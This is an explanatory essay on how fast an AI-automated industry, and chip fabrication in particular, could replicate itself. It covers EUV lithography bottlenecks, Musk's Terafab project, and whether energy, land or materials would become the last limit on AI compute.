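The mathematician John von Neumann developed two of the ideas behind these estimates. In lectures in the late 1940s, he described a machine that could follow instructions to build other machines, including a copy of itself. He also worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Growth is fastest when every industry expands at the same rate, because an industry that falls behind limits the ones that use its products. This work was theoretical and did not include a doubling time for a real factory.

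In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tons would dig up lunar soil, refine it, and make its own machines and solar cells, producing a second factory in about a year. After ten years there would be roughly a thousand. The design relied on robots that could build and repair one another without help, and nobody has built such a factory.

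Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought applied the idea to AI in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to direct human workers at first and robots later. They estimate that if AI could do all the thinking, robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which they wrote with Forethought's MacAskill, treats chip production as one of three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress, alongside better software and better chip designs.

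The most detailed estimate is in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, started from official tables of what each of about 400 American industries bought from the others in 2017. He replaced all workers in the tables with robots and computers, then used von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest possible growth. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), assumes that new buildings take six months to come into use and equipment takes one month. Output then doubles every 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and every nine months if they never stop.

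| Estimate | What copies itself | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study, 1980 | A lunar factory | 1 year | Robots do everything, with a few parts from Earth |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Robot factories | About 1 year | AI does all the thinking, current physical technology |
| Binder, 2026 | All of industry | 9 months to 1.2 years | No workers, 2017 production methods, all output reinvested |
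| Binder, 2026, with consumption | All of industry | 1.2 to 2.2 years | As above, but people consume part of the output |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it looks. They all assume that full automation already works, so none is evidence that it will, and only Binder's is built from records of what real industries buy.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose that an industry's capital, meaning its factories and machines, makes y times its own value in new capital each year, after replacing whatever wears out. Suppose also that new capital takes T years to start working after the industry pays for it. The capital that starts work today then came out of the output of T years ago, when the industry was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). The growth rate g therefore solves:

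g = y · e^(−gT)

The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g. The table gives it in years for different waits.

| Wait before new plant works (T) | Doubling time if y = 1 | Doubling time if y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1 year | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| 2 years | 1.63 | 1.15 |
| 4 years | 2.31 | 1.73 |

An industry that makes its own value in new machines each year doubles in less than a year if each machine starts making others at once. If new machines take two years to start work, the doubling time rises to 1.63 years, and the industry has about 1.35 times as much capital under construction as in use. Waiting also reduces the benefit of better machines. Doubling y, the industry's yearly output divided by the value of its capital, halves the doubling time if there is no wait, but cuts it by only a quarter if the wait is four years.

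*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* applies the same reasoning to each industry separately. Its growth rate before including any waits is about 0.79 a year, so y = 1 is slightly optimistic. It also notes that a builder pays for a factory gradually, so the money is tied up for only about half the construction time on average. A fab that takes two years to build is therefore closer to the one-year row of the table.

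### Why the slowest part matters

As with chips and powered buildings, output can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing essential input. If robots double every year but the machines that print chips double every three years, chips and everything that needs more of them will double every three years.

A part with a long wait can still grow quickly, though. Suppose that 5 percent of an industry's capital takes four years to start working and the rest takes six months. With y = 1, the industry doubles every 1.2 years, compared with 1.0 if all its capital took six months. To grow this fast, it has to order the slow items far ahead and in large numbers. The industry grows almost tenfold during the four-year wait, so these items take up more than a quarter of its investment.

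Binder used this argument when a reader of the first article suggested that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by building more at once. The reader answered that this depends on whether much more spending can so quickly expand a very complex industry with long lead times.

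Binder's plan would require TSMC to order fabs for a market ten times the size of today's, but TSMC currently doubts its customers' forecasts for even the next few years. Though an automated economy might be easier to forecast, someone would still have to risk the money to build the fabs.

The supply of some parts can't grow fast, however early buyers order them. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026), a Chinese news report, and ASML's plans imply about 110 in 2028. At that pace, its output doubles every two and a half years. To keep up with an economy that doubles every 1.2 years, ASML would have to increase its output from about 65 machines in 2026 to nearly 700 in 2030. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, by Patel's count, so mirror production would have to rise from about 1,200 a year to more than 12,000.

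### What automation could shorten in a fab

Construction is the easiest step to speed up. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots working around the clock could build most factories in three to six months. Fabs are harder to build because a cleanroom's ventilation has to replace all the air every three seconds, but Patel thinks Elon Musk could build a cleanroom in a year or two.

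Robots could also speed up installation by working through the night to reassemble each EUV machine, a job that now takes technicians many months, but they would still have to run the tests.

Then engineers have to raise the yield. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin it. AI could search the measurements for the causes of faults much faster than people can, and choose better experiments. But to test a change, engineers have to send real wafers through the fab, which can take weeks or months. Simulations reduce the number of tests only where engineers understand the physics well enough to trust the results.

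At its second Arizona fab, TSMC needs at least 14 months between finishing the building and starting volume production. Assuming construction takes 30 months, the total is 44. If robots cut construction to six months and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 20 months. With y = 1, the doubling time would fall from 2.2 years to 1.5. To bring the doubling time close to one year, the industry would also have to shorten installation and testing.

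Some work in ASML's supply chain may take longer to automate. The light source hits each falling droplet of tin with three laser pulses, each of which has to land exactly. The stages that hold the stencil and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometers. Patel calls the way the mirrors are made "artisanal." Chip factories also depend on extremely pure gases, chemicals and silicon, and a new supplier has to show over many production runs that its material doesn't lower the yield.

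ASML had EUV lithography working in the early 2010s, but needed another five to seven years to make the machines accurate and reliable enough for mass production. Many of the problems probably appeared only when the machines ran for long periods. AI might have solved each one sooner, but it could not have found them all in advance.

### Closure

NASA's designers called the share of its own parts that a self-replicating system can make its closure. They thought their lunar factory could reach 90 to 96 percent, with the rest, such as complex electronics, coming from Earth. A 100-ton factory with 96 percent closure needs 4 tons of imports for each copy. If 40 tons of imports arrive each year, at most ten copies can be made a year, however many factories already exist. The number of factories therefore grows exponentially until imports run short, and linearly after that.

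A system with closure c can make 1/(1 − c) times as much as it imports. Binder applies the same arithmetic to human labor. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the people that robots replace can move to the remaining task. Binder expects engineers to have automated that task too by then.

When robots take over factory jobs, the displaced workers can move to tasks that most people can learn, but they would need years of training to join the few specialists who polish EUV mirrors at Zeiss. If AI learned the specialists' skills, it could share them with any number of robots at once, and the shortage would end much sooner. That depends heavily on how much of their skill the specialists could write down or record, which nobody outside companies like Zeiss knows.

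Closure measured by value can also be misleading. An industry that made everything except EUV machines would have a closure of over 97 percent by value, because those machines cost so little compared with the data centers they make chips for. But its supply of imported EUV machines would still limit how many advanced chips it could make.

The same objection applies to the tables behind Binder's estimate. They describe American production in 2017, but chipmakers began using EUV in mass production only around 2020. Binder checked the result against 18 other wealthy countries, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The calculation measures inputs in dollars, so adding EUV machines would barely change it, and it can't show whether those machines are a bottleneck.

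Lithography machines contain many chips, some of them from Taiwan, so a chip shortage could also delay the machines that make chips, as Patel points out. This dependence is probably mild, because the chips in the machines aren't the most advanced ones.

China's chip industry is a real test of how hard closure is. China has spent heavily for years to build a complete domestic chip supply chain, and Patel says it has more engineers working on this than anyone else. Yet in March 2026, all its 7- and 14-nanometer production still ran on lithography machines from ASML. By 2030, Patel expects China to make its own machines of this older, pre-EUV type and to have working EUV machines, but not to produce many of them. China already has the abundant labor and manufacturing capacity that robots would supply, but it still depends on ASML's machines.

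### How automated is chipmaking now?

Fab floors are already among the most automated workplaces. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes, software routes them, and people mostly maintain the machines and investigate faults. Robots could take over that work too, but they wouldn't add many chips, because the machines already run day and night. Patel estimates EUV output by assuming that each machine runs 90 percent of the time, so perfect maintenance would raise output by at most 11 percent.

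Binder gets the nine-month doubling time by assuming that factories run every hour of the week. Most factories could increase output by using their idle nights and weekends, but fabs have long run around the clock, so they can't gain output this way.

Building a fab is much less automated, because electricians and pipefitters do much of the work by hand. Patel thinks robots might start to help with data-center construction, but less than factory-built modules would.

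Google has already used AI to arrange the circuits on several generations of its AI chips, and chipmakers use machine learning to find defects and adjust their machines. Better designs increase the computing power from each wafer, and better process control increases the number of working chips, but neither adds fabs or lithography machines.

Humanoid robots are still rare in factories, though carmakers have tested small numbers of them on simple jobs such as moving parts. According to Binder, today's AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The hardware is getting cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Buyers would want enormous numbers of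 robots at that rate of return, so the fact that few are in factories suggests that they can't yet do most factory work.

Robots also need chips. Binder's model puts each robot's "brain" in a data center and assumes, from a central estimate of the human brain's computing power, that a server with eight GPUs can do the work of about 130 people. At 12 kilowatts per server, one gigawatt would then replace nearly 11 million workers, and running the robots would use little of the world's compute. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude. If replacing a person took 100 times as much computing, a gigawatt would replace only about 110,000 workers, and a large robot workforce would compete with other uses of AI for compute. Patel adds that robots carry advanced chips on board because they have little power to spare, so millions of humanoids would leave fewer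 chips for data centers.

### Terafab

The most ambitious plan to get around the chip shortage is Terafab, a joint project of Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. It tests whether a rich newcomer can expand chip production much faster than the established companies, though it would not be a self-replicating factory.

Musk said in March 2026 that the project would start with a small fab in Austin that could make and test any kind of chip, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) reports. In August the companies announced a much larger site in southeastern Texas. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) reports plans for 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and 3,000 employees, with $16.8 billion for the first phase. With one worker for about every 33,000 square feet, the factory would be extremely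 automated, though later phases could add more workers.

Terafab plans to make stencils, print chips, package them and test them in one place. According to 张 (2026), in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*, the company says this would cut the time to design a chip from between six and nine months to a few weeks. If it works, engineers could try out changes sooner, which would shorten a step that automation might not otherwise speed up. It would not shorten the time it takes to make a wafer.

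Its goal is to make enough chips each year for 1 terawatt (1,000 GW) of AI compute. Its target for 2032 is 1 million wafers a month, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. By Patel's figures for Rubin, that would supply only about 50 GW of chips a year, and memory would run out slightly before logic. Tesla's chips may need less memory than Rubin, but the difference would have to be huge for that many wafers to supply a terawatt.

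The supply of EUV machines is a further problem. Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 by 2030, which at $400 million each would cost $40 billion, more than twice the first phase's budget. Those 100 machines are about a quarter of what ASML would make from 2027 to 2030 under its present plans. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could make chips for about 29 GW a year. According to 凤凰网, ASML has left nearly all of this demand out of its internal forecasts because it considers the plan too aggressive. Unless ASML expands production, each machine that goes to Terafab leaves one fewer for TSMC or a memory maker, and the world's supply of chips stays about the same.

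Terafab's schedule has already slipped. In October Musk said suppliers would speed up their shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. But the first EUV machine, due by the end of 2026, will now arrive in early 2027 because the test line isn't ready. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, also from October, gives a later date and adds that the machine could sit idle for some time. Terafab plans trial production in mid-2027 at the earliest and volume production from the third quarter of 2028, about two and a half years after the announcement, whereas experienced chipmakers take three to five years to build an advanced fab. Musk has said the schedule may not hold.

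In March, Patel thought Musk could build the cleanroom but did not think he could develop a manufacturing process quickly. Musk is good at recruiting talented people to very difficult projects, but a manufacturing process combines thousands of steps on very expensive machines, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up their skill over decades.

Terafab is now licensing 14A, one of Intel's newest processes, instead of developing its own, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*. This saves years of research, but Intel won't run the factory. Even TSMC, using its own process and engineers, will start N3 production in Arizona almost five years after it did in Taiwan. TSMC chose part of that delay, but Terafab has to learn a newer process and has never made chips. It is talking to TSMC about running the fab, which suggests it knows a license isn't enough.

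Tesla is in talks with Intel to manufacture its next AI chip, AI5, if Terafab is late. AI5 may not reach mass production in 2027 anyway, partly because a design partner gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from customers such as Microsoft and Google. Terafab exists because Musk's companies can't get enough chips, but even if it succeeds, it probably won't ease that shortage in the next two years.

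### The cases for fast and slow replication

One argument for fast replication is that growth has sped up before. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes three periods of exponential growth, in which the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years during foraging, every thousand years during farming, and about every 15 years during the industrial era. Moving to a doubling time of one year would be a smaller speedup than either earlier one. But two transitions are very few to generalize from, and neither shows that another is coming.

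Binder argues more convincingly that machines already make goods fast enough and that a lack of workers holds production back. A country gains nothing from building more factories than its workers can staff, so it consumes about four fifths of what it produces. If robots could staff the factories, owners would reinvest much more. Binder also thinks regulation could slow this but not stop it, because a country that allowed robot factories would soon have far more industry than one that didn't.

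The argument that automation would remove limits on production fits ordinary factories much better than fabs. Labor is a small part of the cost of a wafer, and a shortage of skilled workers is only one reason chipmakers don't build more fabs. They also fear another glut, and they can't get EUV machines faster than ASML makes them. Cheap robots would not remove the fear of a glut, though very profitable robots would give chipmakers a strong reason to risk building more.

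Binder acknowledges part of this problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), which calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough value to replace itself. This is about ten days for computing and 1.6 years for solar power, but it doesn't include the time it takes to build a fab and start it up. The article also says that robots and silicon chips need much longer supply chains than energy or raw materials and could hold growth back more, and that this is hard to work out from first principles.

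Even in the fast case, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time after AGI arrives. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* attributes this to today's economy making too many consumer goods and services and too little of the machinery that makes other machinery. If AGI arrived in 2027, most of the effect on chips would come after 2030, and ASML's existing plans would still largely determine how many EUV machines fabs have in 2030.

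AI could help sooner by getting more out of each machine. ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 watts toward 1,000 so that each machine can print more wafers an hour, and AI could speed up that kind of engineering without any robots. 3D DRAM would also help, by reducing the number of EUV passes. A completely different way of printing chips would help even more. Some companies are trying to make the light with particle accelerators, which Patel considers possible but very complicated. Patel thinks a method that is simple and easy to scale is very unlikely by 2030.

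The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that experts had also thought rockets too complicated for a newcomer, and Dylan Patel conceded that Musk might succeed again. The comparison is fair to Musk but limited, because SpaceX could speed up nearly every step by making most of its rocket parts itself, while Terafab has to buy its most important machines from a single company that doesn't believe Terafab's forecast.

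## Would energy then be the last limit?

If robots could build fabs and lithography machines, chips would eventually become an ordinary mass-produced good, and something else would limit AI compute. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both expect energy to stay scarce. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes robots that run the whole supply chain, from mining to building fabs and data centers, and predicts that the cost of intelligence will "eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". Musk, speaking of a far future without money, called energy "the true currency" because no government can create it by passing a law (PolitiQuote, *Energy is the true currency*).

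Both remarks rest on a distinction economists make between reproducible and non-reproducible inputs. Machines can make more of the first kind, such as chips, buildings and robots, but nobody can make more of the second, such as land. If machines make the reproducible inputs ever more cheaply, the non-reproducible ones must become the scarce ones. Chips consist mostly of common elements, and a factory could in principle reuse the atoms of an old chip. But energy can't be completely recycled, as Lemoine (2025) points out in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, because the heat a chip gives off is much less useful than the electricity it used. Computers therefore need a constant flow of new energy, and the flow that reaches Earth is finite.

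### Rent on what nobody can copy

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used farmland to explain how such inputs earn money. Farmers use the most fertile fields first. When people need more grain, they move to poorer fields, and the owner of a good field can then charge a rent equal to the difference between its harvest and that of the worst field in use. Competition can't remove this rent, because nobody can make more good land.

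Sunny land would work the same way. Suppose that a square meter of solar panel yields 50 watts on average in a desert and 20 watts in a cloudy country, and costs the same in both. While empty desert remains, desert land is nearly free. Once builders need cloudy land too, desert landowners can charge up to the value of the extra 30 watts per square meter. If sunlight ever limited compute, electricity would sell for far more than the cost of making it, and landowners would collect the difference.

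The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz expect something similar from automation in general. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution* quotes their view that growth will "likely be limited by some other irreproducible factor", whose owners would receive all the gains from technical progress. Governments could tax those owners without reducing the factor's supply, since it is fixed. But they work out only the case of land, and their reasoning shows that some fixed input would become scarce, not that it would be energy.

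A fixed input doesn't always stop growth, either. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that it eventually does if its elasticity of substitution with everything else is below one, as in the earlier example of chips and power, and that its share of income then rises toward 100 percent. If the elasticity is exactly one, a fully automated economy keeps growing:

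growth rate = rate of technical progress ÷ income share of the fixed input

If natural resources earned 5 percent of income, technical progress of 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent a year. Their share is now below 5 percent, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise, so there is no sign yet of the rents that Ricardo's theory predicts.

### Power plants are manufactured goods

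The weak step in the argument is the move from energy to electricity. Sunlight is a fixed flow, but a computer can't use it without a solar panel. Factories make solar panels, gas turbines and reactor parts, just as they make chips. As long as the world has spare sunlight, land and fuel, more factories can end a shortage of electricity, because it is a shortage of equipment.

Lemoine builds this distinction into a model of economic growth. The supply of wood depends on a fixed amount of land. A coal mine needs workers and machines throughout its life, while an oil well needs them mainly when it is new. Like an oil well, a solar panel produces energy for years after a single investment, but it doesn't require finding a deposit first. In the model, solar panels are the only source of energy that can drive lasting growth in output per person without technical progress. This growth requires either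 that energy can easily replace labor and machinery in panel factories, or that robots make both the panels and more robots. Panels must also return enough energy relative to what goes into them.

A simplified version of Lemoine's equation for the energy supply shows how the last condition works:

growth rate = s/p − w

Here s is the share of energy that goes into making new panels, p is the energy payback time (the years a panel takes to produce the energy used to make it) and w is the share of panels that wear out each year. If the payback time is one year, panels last 25 years, and half of all energy goes into new panels, the energy supply doubles every 1.5 years. If only a tenth goes into new panels, it doubles every 12 years. Electricity that runs AI models can't also make panels, so an economy that wants rapid growth has to limit computing at first. The loop can also be slow, as in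 Lemoine's simulation of energy-driven growth without robots, where output per person rises by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Much of a panel's mass is needed to make it last decades outdoors. The article describes a thin plastic film that would last only a year, and calculates that a system combining it with batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power line would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After allowing for the factories and for delays, the system could double in size every 16 days at best. This is a rough physical limit, not a forecast, because the film needs a type of solar cell that nobody makes at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests.

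In the same article's model of a fully automated economy, which leaves out construction delays, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Factories for machine tools and steel then become the slowest part. But if the economy replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, it would double every 1.4 years at best, because present-day panels have such a long payback time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and another two years to double again. Electricity could fairly be called the binding constraint in such a solar-powered economy, but the shortage would be of panel factories rather than sunlight.

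Making chips probably takes little energy compared with running them. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 231,000 wafers, most of them for memory. If each wafer took 5,000 kilowatt-hours, which is probably too high for memory, the total would be 1.2 TWh, or what the finished chips would use in about seven weeks at full power. Binder estimates that building an American semiconductor plant takes as much energy as running it for 235 days. If the industry doubled every year, including construction would raise the total to about ten weeks of the chips' energy use.

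### How many doublings are left?

The world's power plants produce about 3.5 terawatts (TW) of electricity on average, and Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of sunlight. AI data centers needed about 30 gigawatts (0.03 TW) at the end of 2025. The table shows how many times that demand would have to double to reach each level. The last column gives the share of the world's land that solar panels would cover if they averaged 40 watts per square meter, the output that Binder's article implies for a sunny site.

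| Power used by AI | Doublings from 30 GW | Share of land under panels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 TW, as much as all electricity today | 7 | 0.06% |
| 60 TW | 11 | 1% |
| 1,730 TW, or 1% of intercepted sunlight | 16 | 29% |
| 6,000 TW | 18 | 100% |

If AI's power use kept doubling every year, it would match the world's current electricity output around 2032 and 1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth around 2041. If it doubled every two years, which is closer to Binder's estimate for an economy without fossil fuels, it would reach those levels around 2039 and 2057.

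Until AI uses as much electricity as the world generates today, AI companies can take some of their power from other users, as they have taken memory from phone makers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent and estimated that it could reach 10 to 30 percent. With 60 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, the share is already above 1 percent, so reaching that range would take three to five more doublings. Beyond that, nearly all the power for further growth would have to come from new plants.

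Converting 1 percent of Earth's sunlight into electricity would require solar panels on nearly a third of all land. The atmosphere reflects or absorbs a large part of the sunlight, most of the rest falls on oceans, and panels convert only about a quarter of what hits them. Less than two more doublings of that output would require covering the rest of the land.

Waste heat would limit fusion and nuclear power sooner than it would limit solar power, because solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Releasing 1,730 TW of new heat would warm the planet nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats heat as the ultimate limit on computing for similar reasons.

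### Materials, land and permission

Some materials would run short before land does. Binder's thin-film system would use up known reserves of cesium and iodine at around 100 TW, and tin near 1,000 TW. The article suggests getting iodine from seawater and designing cells without cesium. Copper is harder to judge because estimates of the amount needed per watt differ. Covering all land with the thin-film system would take 5.3 billion tons, about 3.5 times the world's estimated copper resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives 20 billion tons for only 3,600 TW, over six times as much copper per watt. At that rate, the same resources would run out at about 270 TW, or 13 doublings.

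*Four Ways Learning Econ Makes People Dumber re Future AI* argues that any such shortage probably wouldn't last, because engineers or AI would redesign the product around the missing part. It cites the human brain as proof that a capable computer needs no rare components. The brain shows that such a computer is possible, but not that anyone could soon build one without today's materials. Still, aluminum can already replace copper in many power lines, and companies could mine much poorer ores.

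Poorer ores take more energy to process, and miners already dig up about 200 tons of rock for each ton of copper. Trammell and Korinek think that rare-earth metals won't limit growth permanently as long as there is energy to mine and refine them. If so, using more energy would overcome a shortage of materials, which is one of the better arguments that energy would be the last limit.

Permission is a more serious candidate for the last limit. If voters and governments set aside only 1 percent of the world's land to power AI, the limit would be 60 TW, and AI would reach it after 11 doublings instead of 16 or more. That limit would be a political choice, so people could change it. Binder expects the biggest constraints on an automated economy to be "political rather than physical". But Binder also thinks rivalry between countries would keep governments from banning robot factories, and the same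 rivalry could lead them to give up more land. *Four Ways* says that permits are easy to get for sites off the grid. The trouble with Oracle's New Mexico project suggests otherwise for gas-powered sites, though a solar site would need no pipeline.

### Demand and efficiency

Energy can be the last limit only if people still want more compute when they reach it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a simple economy to show that cheap automated goods don't always make fixed inputs more valuable. People buy an automated good, an input in fixed supply and everything else, and their spending on the fixed input is always proportional to their spending on everything else. Suppose they spend half as much on the fixed input as on everything else, and the economy has $100 of resources. If the automated good uses $40 of them, $60 is left for everything else, and the owners of the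 fixed input earn $30. If automation lets people spend only $20 on the automated good, the owners earn $40, but if lower prices lead people to spend $60 on it, the owners earn only $20.

The result applies poorly to energy, because Song's automated good uses none of the fixed input, while AI uses a lot of electricity. In a closer case from the same paper, the fixed input caps how much of the automated good can be made, and the input's owners keep earning a rent for as long as customers want more than the cap allows. Korinek and Suh (2024) similarly suggest in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that compute may earn very high returns until enough of it exists, and then only the same return as other machinery.

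Better chips would postpone the energy limit by doing more calculations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips do about 10¹³ calculations per joule and that current technology could improve on that about 200-fold. The theoretical limit for ordinary computing comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If a calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, about 3 million times better than today. Forethought describes the estimate as rough, and computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle exceed this limit.

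If computing per watt grew 40 percent a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years and a 3-million-fold gain about 44. A 200-fold gain is equivalent to between seven and eight doublings of power, so AI companies using no more than today's 3.5 TW could then do as much computing as 700 TW would allow with present chips.

### Which stage are people talking about?

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman why companies don't just make more GPUs, and Altman answered, "Because we need to make more electrons" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He named natural gas as the short-term remedy and expected fusion and solar power to dominate later. His answer was a fair account of that autumn's shortage of power plants and grid connections, but it has little to do with how much energy the planet receives.

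Altman's prediction about the cost of intelligence concerns a later stage and needs a stronger assumption, that automation will make chips and buildings cheaper much faster than it makes electricity cheaper. If robots cut the cost of both data centers and solar panels by 90 percent, electricity would be as small a share of the total as it is now. It would become the main cost only if land, fuel, permits or slow factories kept its price up. Altman's remark about new kinds of chips is more persuasive. Altman said that if the industry switched to computing with light, companies would have to spend again on everything except energy. Power plants would keep their value even if the switch made every existing fab and GPU obsolete.

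Binder, like Trammell and Korinek, accepts that a fixed input could eventually slow growth but thinks this is too far off to matter for the first several doublings. Binder's calculations support this view, provided that factories can copy themselves and people allow the construction. If making some part of a lithography machine is hard to automate, chips could remain the limit for decades, and the world would never get near the sunlight limit.

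*In Musk We Trust?* (Sen, 2026) reports that Musk, who had earlier named energy as the future currency, added mass in February 2026. He was replying to a post about solar-powered computing in orbit, which would grow from 100 GW to 16 million TW in 30 years. That is 27 doublings, about one a year, and it ends at roughly 90 times all the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Builders in space could collect far more energy, and their limit would be how fast they could turn material into panels and chips.
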